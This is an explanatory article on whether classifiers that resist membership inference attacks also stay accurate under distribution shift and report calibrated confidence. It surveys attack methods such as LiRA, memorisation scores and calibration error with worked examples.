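# Does a model that treats training and unseen data alike also handle unfamiliar inputs and report calibrated confidence?

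## What is being compared: memorisation, accuracy under shift and calibrated confidence

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples, such as chest X-rays with diagnoses, and then assigns labels to new inputs. For each input, it outputs a probability for every possible label. The label with the highest probability is its prediction, and that probability is its confidence. Classifiers tend to be more confident, and more often right, on the examples they learned from than on fresh ones, so anyone who can query a model may be able to work out which examples it was trained on. This fails for some models because their outputs look the same on training and fresh examples.

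When a model treats training and unseen data alike, people often take this as a sign that it memorised little and learned something general. The question is whether such a model also stays accurate when its inputs come from a different source than its training data, and whether it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Researchers measure memorisation, accuracy under shift and calibration separately, so the definitions come first.

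### Members, non-members and membership tests

A member is an example that was in the model's training set, and a non-member is one that was not. A membership inference attack, or membership test, uses the model's behaviour to guess which of the two an example is. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied an attacker who saw only the probabilities the model returned for a given record. The attacker trained shadow models, which imitate the target model, on similar data. Because the attacker assembled the shadow models' training sets, the attacker knew which records were in each one. The attacker labelled the shadow models' outputs "in" or "out" and used them to train a second classifier, which guessed whether a record was in the target model's training set.

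A much simpler test does nearly as well. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, write it as

$$I(x, y) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ F(x)_y \ge \tau_y, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $F(x)_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$ of input $x$, and $\tau_y$ is a threshold that the attacker sets for each label using a shadow model. A result of 1 means "member". The test works because lowering the loss on the training examples pushes the probability of their correct labels towards 1. On a classifier of shopping records with 99.8% accuracy on training data and 80.9% on fresh data, the threshold test was correct 67.1% of the time, compared with 67.6% for a neural network built for the task and 50% for random guessing. Song and Mittal also describe a cruder test that predicts "member" whenever the classifier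 is correct, and one that uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels. The entropy test ignores the true label, so it can't tell whether a confident prediction is correct.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) scores such tests with a game. Someone draws a training set, trains a model on it and flips a fair coin. Depending on the coin, the attacker gets either a random training example or a fresh draw from the same population, and has to say which. Membership advantage is twice the probability of a right guess, minus one. This equals the true positive rate (the share of members that the test flags) minus the false positive rate (the share of non-members that it flags). A test with a true positive rate of 0.62 and a false positive rate of 0.55 has an advantage of 0.07. It guesses right 53.5% of the time, only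 slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

That average can hide individual examples, though. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, doubt that these attacks threaten privacy under realistic conditions, but they accept that some examples may stay vulnerable even in models that do not overfit. Many researchers now report how many members a test identifies at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less.

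Membership indistinguishability means that no test in a stated class separates members from non-members better than chance. The class must be stated because a defence that works against some tests can fail against others. Song and Mittal found this when they re-examined MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to a model's outputs. On a dataset of location check-ins, the neural-network attacks used by MemGuard's developers reached 50.1% accuracy, which is chance, but the threshold test reached 69.1%.

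### The generalisation gap and the memorisation score

The generalisation gap is a model's error on fresh data from the training distribution minus its error on the training data. For the shopping classifier it is 18.9 percentage points. A model with a large gap overfits. The threshold for "large" is a convention, and Jebreel and colleagues chose a deliberately permissive one of 10 percentage points of accuracy.

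The gap describes a whole model. For a single example, researchers use the memorisation score, an idea that goes back to *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). It compares models that had the example in their training set with models that did not:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}\big(h(x_i) = y_i\big) \; - \; \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}\big(h(x_i) = y_i\big)$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ is the training set, $S \setminus i$ is the same set without example $i$, and $h$ is the trained model. The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. Suppose 90 of 100 models label a strange photograph of a cat correctly when trained with it, but only 20 of 100 do when trained without it. The photograph's memorisation score is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores close to zero, because the other cat photographs are enough for a model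 to learn to label it correctly.

Computing the score as defined is impractical for most datasets. For 50,000 examples, getting the standard deviation below 0.1 would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and estimated each image's score by comparing models trained with and without it. About 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or higher, so memorisation in this sense is common in networks that work well.

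The memorisation score depends only on whether the predicted label is right. An easy example may score zero and still be recognisable as a member of the training set, if training on it raises the model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.99. A membership test and a memorisation score can therefore give conflicting results for the same model, even before shift or calibration is considered.

### Distribution shift

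Everything so far compares training data with new data from the same source. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as out-of-distribution (OOD) when the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from that of the training data. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, as when a hospital images the same diseases with a new scanner. Under semantic shift, that relation changes. The frequency of the labels can also change, and real data often combine several kinds of shift. For example, the chest X-ray data in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) differ in scanner, patient population and how common disease is.

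OOD accuracy is the share of shifted inputs that a model labels correctly. OOD detection is the separate task of using the model's outputs to flag inputs unlike the training data. A model may mislabel every foggy photograph even though its outputs make those photographs easy to flag, so success at detection is not evidence of accuracy.

### Calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

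$$\Pr\big(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Among predictions made with confidence 0.8, in other words, 80% should be correct. With finite data nobody can check this for every value of $p$, so the usual practice is to sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

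$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the fraction of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their average confidence. If a model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9 and 80 are correct, that bin has a calibration gap of 0.10. If it makes another 100 at confidence 0.6 and 60 are correct, that bin has no gap, and the ECE over all 200 predictions is 0.05.

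High accuracy does not guarantee a low ECE. Guo and colleagues compared a small, old network design with a 110-layer one on the same image task. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that ECE can depend on the choice of bins and is unstable on small test sets. They also use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true labels, which needs no bins.

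### Two toy models

None of these properties follows from another by definition, and two artificial models are enough to show it.

The first model attaches confidence 0.99 to every prediction and is right 70% of the time on both training data and fresh data, so its generalisation gap is zero. The threshold test cannot distinguish members from non-members. The correct label has probability 0.99 when the model is right and at most 0.01 when it is wrong, so a threshold of 0.5 flags 70% of each group. Any other test that uses only confidence and correctness, pooled over examples, fails for the same reason. Yet the model is badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.99 − 0.70 = 0.29. This description doesn't determine its accuracy on inputs from a new source, which could be 70% or 20%.

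The second model faces a yes-or-no task in which half of all cases are "yes", and it outputs 0.5 for every input. It has memorised nothing, and its constant output gives a membership test nothing to use. It is also perfectly calibrated. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this is true of any classifier that always outputs the base rate, which here is the overall frequency of "yes". Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) use the same case in *Beyond Accuracy* to argue that calibration alone can be uninformative.

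If the base rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, as it might when a screening programme's model is used in a specialist clinic, the model still outputs 0.5 but 80% of cases are now "yes", so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30. If the model resolves ties by answering "yes", its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. The same shift can therefore improve accuracy while worsening calibration, in a model whose outputs give no way to recognise its training data.

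### Why people expect the properties to go together

Toy models prove only that an exception is possible. The expectation comes from results on real models, starting with Shokri and colleagues' attacks on classifiers trained on Google's commercial platform. In the table, precision is the share of records flagged as members of the training set that really were members. Half of the records were members, so guessing gives 0.5. The number after "Purchase" is the number of labels.

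| Dataset | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.006 | 0.503 |
| Purchase, 2 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.015 | 0.505 |
| Purchase, 10 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.133 | 0.550 |
| Purchase, 20 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.219 | 0.590 |
| Purchase, 50 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.860 |
| Purchase, 100 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.340 | 0.935 |
| Location | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.327 | 0.678 |
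| Texas hospital stays | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.151 | 0.657 |

The attack fails where the gap is close to zero, and its precision rises with the gap across the Purchase rows. Shokri and colleagues also measured prediction uncertainty, using entropy scaled from 0 (all probability on one label) to 1 (an even spread). Uncertainty visibly differed between members and non-members where the attack succeeded, which ties membership to confidence as well as to accuracy.

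A larger gap between training and test accuracy does not always mean more leakage. In the Purchase rows, the number of labels grows with the gap, and more labels give the attacker more information. The Location model has a slightly larger gap than the 50-label Purchase model but leaks far less. Shokri and colleagues suggest that the attack on the Adult model failed either because the model does not overfit or because its two outputs, which always sum to one, carry too little information for the attacker. The second explanation is unrelated to how well the model generalises. They also found that an Amazon-trained model with a gap of 0.496 leaked less than a Google-trained model with a gap of 0.343, and concluded that overfitting is not the only cause of leakage. Yeom and colleagues later proved that overfitting is sufficient for an attack but not necessary.

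Methods against overfitting appeared to improve both privacy and accuracy, but only up to a point. When Shokri and colleagues added a moderate penalty on large weights to a shopping classifier, test accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.72 and attack accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.77. On the hospital data, the model with the heaviest penalty treated members and non-members nearly alike because it had learned very little about either. Attack accuracy fell to 0.52, close to chance, and test accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.35.

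The expectation about calibration rests on a second regularity. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) observed that networks are usually well calibrated on their training data, and that their calibration worsens on fresh data by no more than their error does. If both observations hold, a small generalisation gap implies a small ECE, but they note that neither holds universally. The first toy model is an exception because its ECE is already 0.29 on the training data.

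Models with higher accuracy on familiar data often have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) calls this a useful heuristic and notes that it fails on some benchmarks. Even where it holds, the pattern concerns the level of accuracy, whereas a zero gap means only that accuracy on training data and on fresh data is equal, and both can be low.

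### Three claims

The opening question therefore combines three claims that need separate evidence: that models whose training examples are hard to tell apart from unseen data have high out-of-distribution accuracy, that they are calibrated on fresh data from the training distribution, and that they stay calibrated when the distribution shifts.

Measurements on real models suggest that calibration on familiar data and calibration under shift should be treated as separate claims. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers and found that improving calibration under shift often makes it worse on familiar data. Lehmann and colleagues tested models on satellite and aerial pictures, some pretrained on such pictures and others on ordinary photographs. On two datasets of clean images, the two groups had almost the same ECE, 0.023 and 0.024. Under simulated cloud, it rose to 0.44 for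 the models pretrained on satellite and aerial pictures and to 0.25 for the others.

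## What a failed membership test shows

Each of these claims starts from a model whose training examples are hard to tell apart from unseen data. The usual evidence is a membership test that did no better than chance. That result can mean that the model memorised little, but it can also mean that the test was weak, that an average hid a few identifiable training examples, or that the researchers chose unsuitable non-members for comparison.

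### From a failed test to a zero gap

Yeom and colleagues tie leakage to overfitting with a very simple attack. Suppose the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the true label, never exceeds a constant $B$. The attacker computes the model's loss $\ell$ on the example and answers "non-member" with probability $\ell / B$, and "member" otherwise. A loss of zero always produces the answer "member", and the maximum loss never does. The membership advantage of this attack is

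$$\mathrm{Adv} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{fresh}}\left[\frac{\ell}{B}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}\left[\frac{\ell}{B}\right] = \frac{R_{\text{gen}}}{B}$$

The middle expression is the rate of "non-member" answers on fresh examples minus the rate on training examples. This difference equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. $R_{\text{gen}}$ is the generalisation gap in loss, averaged over training sets.

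For a classifier, the simplest loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Then $B = 1$ and the attacker no longer needs any randomness. The attacker answers "member" exactly when the model is right, so the advantage equals the generalisation gap in error. On Song and Mittal's shopping classifier, this attack has an advantage of 0.189, compared with 0.342 for their threshold test, which also uses the model's confidence.

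Similarly, for models that predict a number, the attacker's advantage depends only on how widely the errors spread on fresh data relative to training data. This assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution and that the attacker knows both spreads. The advantage is zero when the spreads are equal, and Yeom and colleagues' formula gives about 0.32 when the spread on fresh data is twice as large.

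Overfitting is therefore sufficient for leakage. It follows that if even the attack based on correctness has no advantage, the model is no more accurate on its training data than on fresh data from the same distribution. This is the firmest conclusion anyone can draw from a failed test. The theorem doesn't establish how accurate the model is on either set, or on data from any other distribution.

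### Leakage without overfitting

A model can have no generalisation gap and still reveal which examples it was trained on. Yeom and colleagues prove this with a rigged training program that shares secret keys with the attacker. For every training example, the program uses each key to compute a scrambled input and a scrambled label, and the trained model returns that label when given that input. On ordinary inputs the model behaves as it would without the rigging, so its generalisation gap barely changes. To test an example, the attacker scrambles it with the same keys and checks whether the model returns the matching labels. With yes-or-no labels and ten keys, a non-member passes by luck about once in a thousand times. Yeom and colleagues also trained image networks on such scrambled examples, and the attacker could recover membership even though the networks lost very little accuracy. A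 test that queried these networks only on the original examples could easily miss the leak.

Models can also leak membership when their training has not been rigged. Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, attacked classifiers of handwritten digits, census records and tumour samples whose accuracy on training and test data differed by less than 0.01. They targeted only records with few neighbours, meaning few other records that similar models represent in nearly the same way, because a record with close neighbours has no distinctive effect on the model. They then compared the target model's loss on each chosen record with the losses of reference models trained without it, and flagged the record as a member if the target model's loss was lower than almost all of the others.

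Only 16 of 20,000 digit images passed the selection. With a cut-off of 1%, the attack flagged these images in 73.88% of the models trained on them, and 93.36% of its flags were correct. With a much stricter cut-off, it still identified 24% of the memberships with no false positives. The other datasets gave weaker results. On the tumour data, the attack flagged only nine cases, eight of them correctly, and identified 3.2% of the memberships.

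The 16 images are 0.08% of the 20,000 total. Based on Long and colleagues' counts, the attack's advantage on these 16 is about 0.69. If it guessed randomly on the rest, its advantage over all the images would be roughly 0.0005, too small for an ordinary experiment to distinguish from zero.

Their experiment with shorter training is even stronger evidence against the idea that a small gap between training and test accuracy means little memorisation. After 1,000 training epochs, the digit classifier had an accuracy of 0.97 on training data and 0.96 on test data. After 10,000 epochs, the figures were 0.99 and 0.98. The gap was 0.01 both times, but the share of memberships that the attack caught among the selected images rose from 6% to 74%. The selection differed somewhat, with 28 images in the first case and 16 in the second. Under a looser selection rule, a penalty on large weights cut the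 number of vulnerable images from 52 to 1. The attack could still identify that image with high precision, although the paper gives the share of models in which this worked as 34% in one place and 4% in another.

Sometimes a record leaves no trace in the model's answer to that record but can be detected from its answers to others. For one person in the census data, querying the model on the person's own record with the 1% cut-off never revealed membership. Querying it on 15 other records, all artificially generated, revealed membership in 14% of the models trained on that person's data, with no false positives. Long and colleagues conclude that records are exposed by their unique influence on the model, and that overfitting is only one form of this influence.

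Overfitting may not fully explain why leakage and the generalisation gap so often rise together. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization*, propose that the two have common causes. They trained many networks, ran six attacks on them and fitted causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, with an equation for each variable. They found that two properties of training, bias and variance, influenced both generalisation and attack accuracy. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of models trained on different training sets. Variance is how much the predictions change from one training set to another. Variance would matter for membership because a model whose answers depend heavily on its training examples will often answer differently on an example if it was trained on it.

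Baluta and colleagues formalised nine explanations from earlier work under two loss functions and refuted 7 of the resulting 18 hypotheses. They also showed that a simple correlation can mislead. When they pooled two network designs of various sizes, a larger gap between performance on training and unseen data went with a more accurate attack, but within each design it went with a less accurate one. The estimated increase in attack accuracy between networks with gaps of 0.007 and 0.914 fell from 0.47 to 0.30 once they held the number of parameters fixed.

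These estimates depend on the assumed diagram. For another attack, the estimated effect of the same change in the gap was 0.12 or 0.68, depending on whether the distance between members and non-members was assumed to influence the attack directly. The exact sizes are therefore not very reliable, but the more general point still holds that a training method may shrink the gap without removing everything that makes members recognisable. Baluta and colleagues found this for defences based on regularisation, which discourages overfitting.

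### A separate comparison for each example

Most early attacks used one threshold for all examples. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that calibrating the threshold to each example greatly improves them. Calibration helps because examples differ in difficulty. A network may give a plain photograph of a horse a confidence of 0.99 whether or not it was in the training set, but give an odd photograph 0.99 only if it was. A single threshold classifies both photographs the same way, even though the score is evidence of membership only for the odd one.

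Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, built the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) to correct this. For a given example, it works as follows:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the example in the training set and half without it.
2. The attacker records the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives to the example's correct label and converts it to $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raw probabilities pile up near 0 and 1, whereas the converted values roughly follow a normal distribution.
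3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values from the models trained with the example, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$, and another to the values from the models trained without it, with mean $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$.
4. The attacker queries the target model, converts its answer to $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ and computes the ratio

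$$\Lambda = \frac{p\big(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})\big)}{p\big(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})\big)}$$

A ratio well above 1 means that the target model's answer is much more typical of models trained with the example.

Suppose the target model gives both photographs a confidence of 0.99, so that $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ is about 4.6. For the odd photograph, suppose the converted values average 5 when it is in the training set and 2 when it is not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The ratio is then about 27, which is strong evidence of membership. For the plain photograph, suppose the averages are 5.4 and 5, with the same standard deviation. The ratio is then about 0.8, so the same confidence is slight evidence against membership.

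An "offline" version of the attack takes less compute because it trains only the models without the example. It then measures how unlikely the target model's confidence would be if the example were a non-member. Carlini and colleagues found that this version caught at most 20% fewer members than the full attack at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

LiRA's design follows the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which thresholding the true likelihood ratio gives the highest possible true positive rate at any fixed false positive rate. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it uses one number per query and assumes a normal distribution. Even if LiRA fails, that doesn't prove every test would fail.

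### Why average success and confident identification disagree

Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any given user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes some users completely, while the second is useless.

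Real attacks show the same pattern. Carlini and colleagues trained a network on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and reached 92% accuracy on test data. An attack that inferred membership from a single threshold on the loss was right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest losses, which should be the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest losses, it was always right to label them non-members. The attack's average success came from recognising photographs that the network had not been trained on.

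This is why they recommend reporting the share of members caught at a very low false positive rate. A random guess at a false positive rate of 0.1% catches 0.1% of members. On CIFAR-10 the two ways of scoring rank the attacks differently:

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold on the loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Modified entropy, with a threshold per label | 59.5% | 0.1% |
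| Confident guesses about outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Long and colleagues' outlier attack looks nearly harmless by average accuracy, but it beats both threshold attacks at low false positive rates. The generalisation gap also predicts an attack's average success better than its success at low false positive rates. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models had perfect training accuracy, but their test accuracy was 90% on CIFAR-10 and 65% on ImageNet. LiRA's average success was lower on the CIFAR-10 models, as their smaller gap would suggest, but those models were easier to attack at low false positive rates.

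Another common average is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5. Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, ran several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 networks. A simple attack based on the loss had an AUC of 0.58 but caught no members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. The offline version of LiRA had a lower AUC, 0.55, but caught 1.33% of members at the same false positive rate, over a hundred times the chance rate.

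Niu and colleagues' own attack starts from LiRA's ratio and compares it with the ratios of randomly chosen reference examples that the target model was not trained on. An earlier attack, RMIA, reduces each such comparison to a yes or a no. Niu and colleagues instead measure its strength as the probability that a non-member would score so much higher, then combine the results in a way that lets a few very strong comparisons dominate. On CIFAR-10, with shadow models trained both with and without each example, the attack had an AUC of 0.72 and caught 4.45% of members at the 0.01% rate, against 3.27% for LiRA. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it caught 16.8% against LiRA's 11.6%. The CIFAR-10 networks were the same for each attack, so an auditor who had run only the offline LiRA and looked only at its AUC of 0.55 would have badly underestimated how much the networks leak.

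*Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* (Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, 2026) reports two figures that need the same care. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki trained networks on CIFAR-10 by federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. A confidence threshold had an AUC of 0.537 on a normally trained network and 0.943 on one they deliberately overfitted by training it on a tenth of the data without the usual random changes to the images. These AUCs should not be read as accuracies. The generalisation gaps were 5.4 and 45.1 percentage points respectively, so average leakage grew with overfitting.

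At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the same threshold caught 0.9% of the normal network's members, which is chance, and only 2.1% of the overfitted network's. The second figure is probably so low because the overfitted network was also extremely confident about some fresh photographs, so no threshold could isolate members without flagging these too. A second score, based on how confidence falls as the image is progressively blurred, had a lower AUC on the overfitted network, 0.735, but caught 6.5% of members. These percentages are rough, because 1% of the 1,000 non-members is only ten photographs. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki did not attack either network with a per-example likelihood ratio, so the 0.537 shows only that confidence alone hardly separates members from non-members on average. The network may still have memorised particular photographs.

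### When chance-level performance is good evidence

The most useful comparison applies a weak test and a strong one to the same models, across a range of training methods. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) did this with 256 shadow models per setting, using each in turn as the target. It compared standard training, training that combined several methods against overfitting, and the same methods applied to a network pretrained on ImageNet. In the table, the loss ratio is the average test loss divided by the average training loss, and GTSRB is a collection of traffic-sign photographs. The last two columns give the share of members caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where random guessing would catch 0.1%.

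| Data and training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | One threshold | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 99.94% | 93.63% | 71.0 | 0.10% | 10.27% |
| CIFAR-10, against overfitting | 98.78% | 94.09% | 1.88 | 0.11% | 2.72% |
| CIFAR-10, the same with pretraining | 98.70% | 97.00% | 1.36 | 0.11% | 0.52% |
| GTSRB, standard | 99.30% | 98.69% | 1.37 | 0.10% | 0.27% |
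| GTSRB, against overfitting, with pretraining | 99.29% | 98.94% | 1.01 | 0.13% | 0.11% |

The single threshold is at or near chance in every row. At this false positive rate, its failure is almost no evidence of low memorisation, because it fails equally on a model where LiRA identifies a tenth of the members and on one where LiRA identifies practically none. LiRA's failure in the last row is much better evidence, because the attack used hundreds of shadow models and succeeded on other models under the same protocol, yet its AUC here was only 0.517. Even there, a variant that pools its variance estimates across examples caught 0.23% of members, about twice the chance rate, so it is safer to conclude that there was very little memorisation than that there was none.

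The models became harder to attack partly because training made them less confident about members, and not always because it made them better on fresh data. On CIFAR-10, the methods against overfitting raised the average training loss from 0.003 to 0.135 and the test loss from 0.227 to 0.254. On CIFAR-100, the share of members that LiRA caught fell to about a fifth, from 15.8% to 3.1%, while training accuracy fell from 96.8% to 79.8% and test accuracy from 69.3% to 68.2%. Pretraining did improve accuracy on CIFAR-100, to 83.6%, but those models had also learned from a million other photographs.

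The traffic-sign models in the last row, which best resisted the attack, seem markedly underconfident, even on familiar data. They were right 98.9% of the time, but their average test loss was 0.3175, which corresponds to a typical probability (the geometric mean) of about 0.73 on the correct label. The standard traffic-sign models had a test loss of 0.061, or a typical probability of 0.94.

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues are mainly concerned with privacy, and some of their reasons for doubting the attacks have no bearing on memorisation. A real attacker cannot see who was in the training set and has to set the threshold using shadow models. When the team did this with a target false positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA's actual rate on the CIFAR-10 models trained to reduce overfitting averaged 0.033%. If only 1% of the candidates are members, about a third of those flagged as members at that rate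 are not. These errors protect the people in the data, but they do not mean that the model memorised less. A researcher who trained the model and has the membership list can set the threshold exactly.

Attacks also expose different examples from run to run. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated runs of six leading attacks, including LiRA, flagged sets of members that overlapped by less than 40% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Missing an example in one test is therefore poor evidence that the training procedure never memorises it.

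### Non-members from another distribution

All of this assumes that members and non-members come from the same distribution. Yeom and colleagues build this assumption into their membership game by drawing non-members from the same population as the training set. Any given example is equally likely to be drawn as a member or as a non-member, so the example alone gives the attacker no information about which it is, and any advantage the attacker gains must come from the model.

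Suppose instead that the training images come from one hospital and the non-members from another. Write $P$ for the training distribution and $Q$ for the other one. The measured advantage then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_Q = \underbrace{(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_P)}_{\text{membership}} + \underbrace{(\mathrm{FPR}_P - \mathrm{FPR}_Q)}_{\text{shift}}$$

Here $\mathrm{TPR}$ is the true positive rate, and $\mathrm{FPR}_P$ and $\mathrm{FPR}_Q$ are the false positive rates on fresh examples from each distribution. If the test answers "member" whenever the model is right, these three rates are the model's accuracies. If the model is right on 92% of its training images, 90% of fresh images from the same hospital and 60% of images from the other hospital, the measured advantage is 0.32. Membership accounts for 0.02 of it and the change of hospital for 0.30.

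An easy control is to train a classifier to separate the supposed members from the non-members using the examples alone, without querying the target model, and then test it on held-out examples. If both groups come from the same distribution, the classifier can't beat chance. If it does beat chance, the groups differ in some way that has nothing to do with the model, such as a scanner artefact or the dates mentioned in the texts. Date differences are a particular hazard for attacks on text models. A membership test that only matches this classifier gives no evidence of leakage, however high its score.

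The error can also hide leakage. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that mismatched data can make leakage look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose the model is right on 90% of its training images and 80% of new images from the same source, but the non-members come from an easier source on which it is also right 90% of the time. The correctness test would then show an advantage of zero, although the generalisation gap is 10 percentage points and a properly matched test would find it.

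Some experiments on models trained to generalise across domains take their non-members from new domains. With this mismatch, the advantage measured by the correctness test is training accuracy minus accuracy on the new domain. A model can then score zero only if it is as accurate on the new domain as on its training data. A link between "indistinguishability" and robustness to shift would therefore appear in the results by construction, even if memorisation had nothing to do with it.

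## How calibration carries over from training data to unseen data

When members and non-members do come from the same distribution, indistinguishability has a provable consequence for calibration. The argument runs as follows:

1. Calibration error combines averages over examples, and each average depends only on the model's confidence and the true label.
2. If no membership test beats chance, every such average is the same on training data as on fresh data from the same distribution.
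3. The model is calibrated on its training data.
4. The model is therefore calibrated on fresh data.

The argument is mathematical except for the assumption that the model is calibrated on its training data, which is an empirical claim about how networks learn and is sometimes false.

### Calibration error as a set of membership tests

Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, work with a property called distributional generalisation. Ordinary generalisation means that a model's average loss is similar on training and fresh data. Distributional generalisation demands the same of every bounded quantity that anyone could compute from an example and the model. A training procedure has it at level $\delta$ if, for every function $\phi$ with values between 0 and 1,

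$$\Big| \mathbb{E}_{S,\; z \sim S}\, \phi(z; \theta) \; - \; \mathbb{E}_{S,\; z \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \phi(z; \theta) \Big| \le \delta$$

$S$ is a training set drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\theta$ is the model trained on $S$. The example $z$ comes from $S$ in the first term and is unseen in the second.

If $\phi$ is the probability that a tester answers "member", the first term is the true positive rate and the second is the false positive rate. Distributional generalisation at level $\delta$ therefore means no membership test has an advantage above $\delta$, even if the tester can inspect the model's parameters. The smallest such $\delta$ is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that earlier work on membership attacks measured the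 attacker's advantage this way.

This definition averages over training sets, so it can hide large differences between individual models. Kulynych and colleagues describe an artificial training procedure for a yes-or-no task. Its models are wrong about half the time on fresh data, but half of them make no errors on their training data and the other half get every training example wrong. Guessing "member" whenever the model is right has an advantage of about 0.5 on the first kind of model and −0.5 on the second. The average is zero, and the procedure satisfies the definition with $\delta = 0$. Yet someone who saw a training error of zero would wrongly expect the model to do well on fresh data.

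Strong distributional generalisation closes this loophole by taking the absolute difference for each trained model before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\, \Big| \mathbb{E}_{z \sim S}\, \phi(z; \theta) - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \phi(z; \theta) \Big| \le \delta$$

The condition limits how far above or below chance each membership test can perform on an average trained model. The artificial procedure fails this condition for any $\delta$ much below 0.5.

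Calibration comes in because each bin of the calibration error has the form of such a test. Suppose $f(x)$ is the model's probability of "yes", and $y$ is 1 if the true answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise. For the bin from $p$ to $p + \tau$, define

$$\phi_p(x, y) = (y - p) \ \text{ if } f(x) \text{ is in the bin, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The absolute value of its average over a dataset is what the bin contributes to the calibration error. (Kulynych and colleagues use the bin's lower edge in place of its average confidence, which changes the total by at most the bin width.) Strong distributional generalisation limits how much each of these averages can differ between training and fresh data. Adding up the $1/\tau$ bins gives their result:

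$$\Big| \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{fresh}}\big] \Big| \le \frac{\delta}{\tau}$$

With $\delta = 0.005$ and ten bins, the expected calibration errors differ by at most 0.05. With fifty bins the limit is 0.25.

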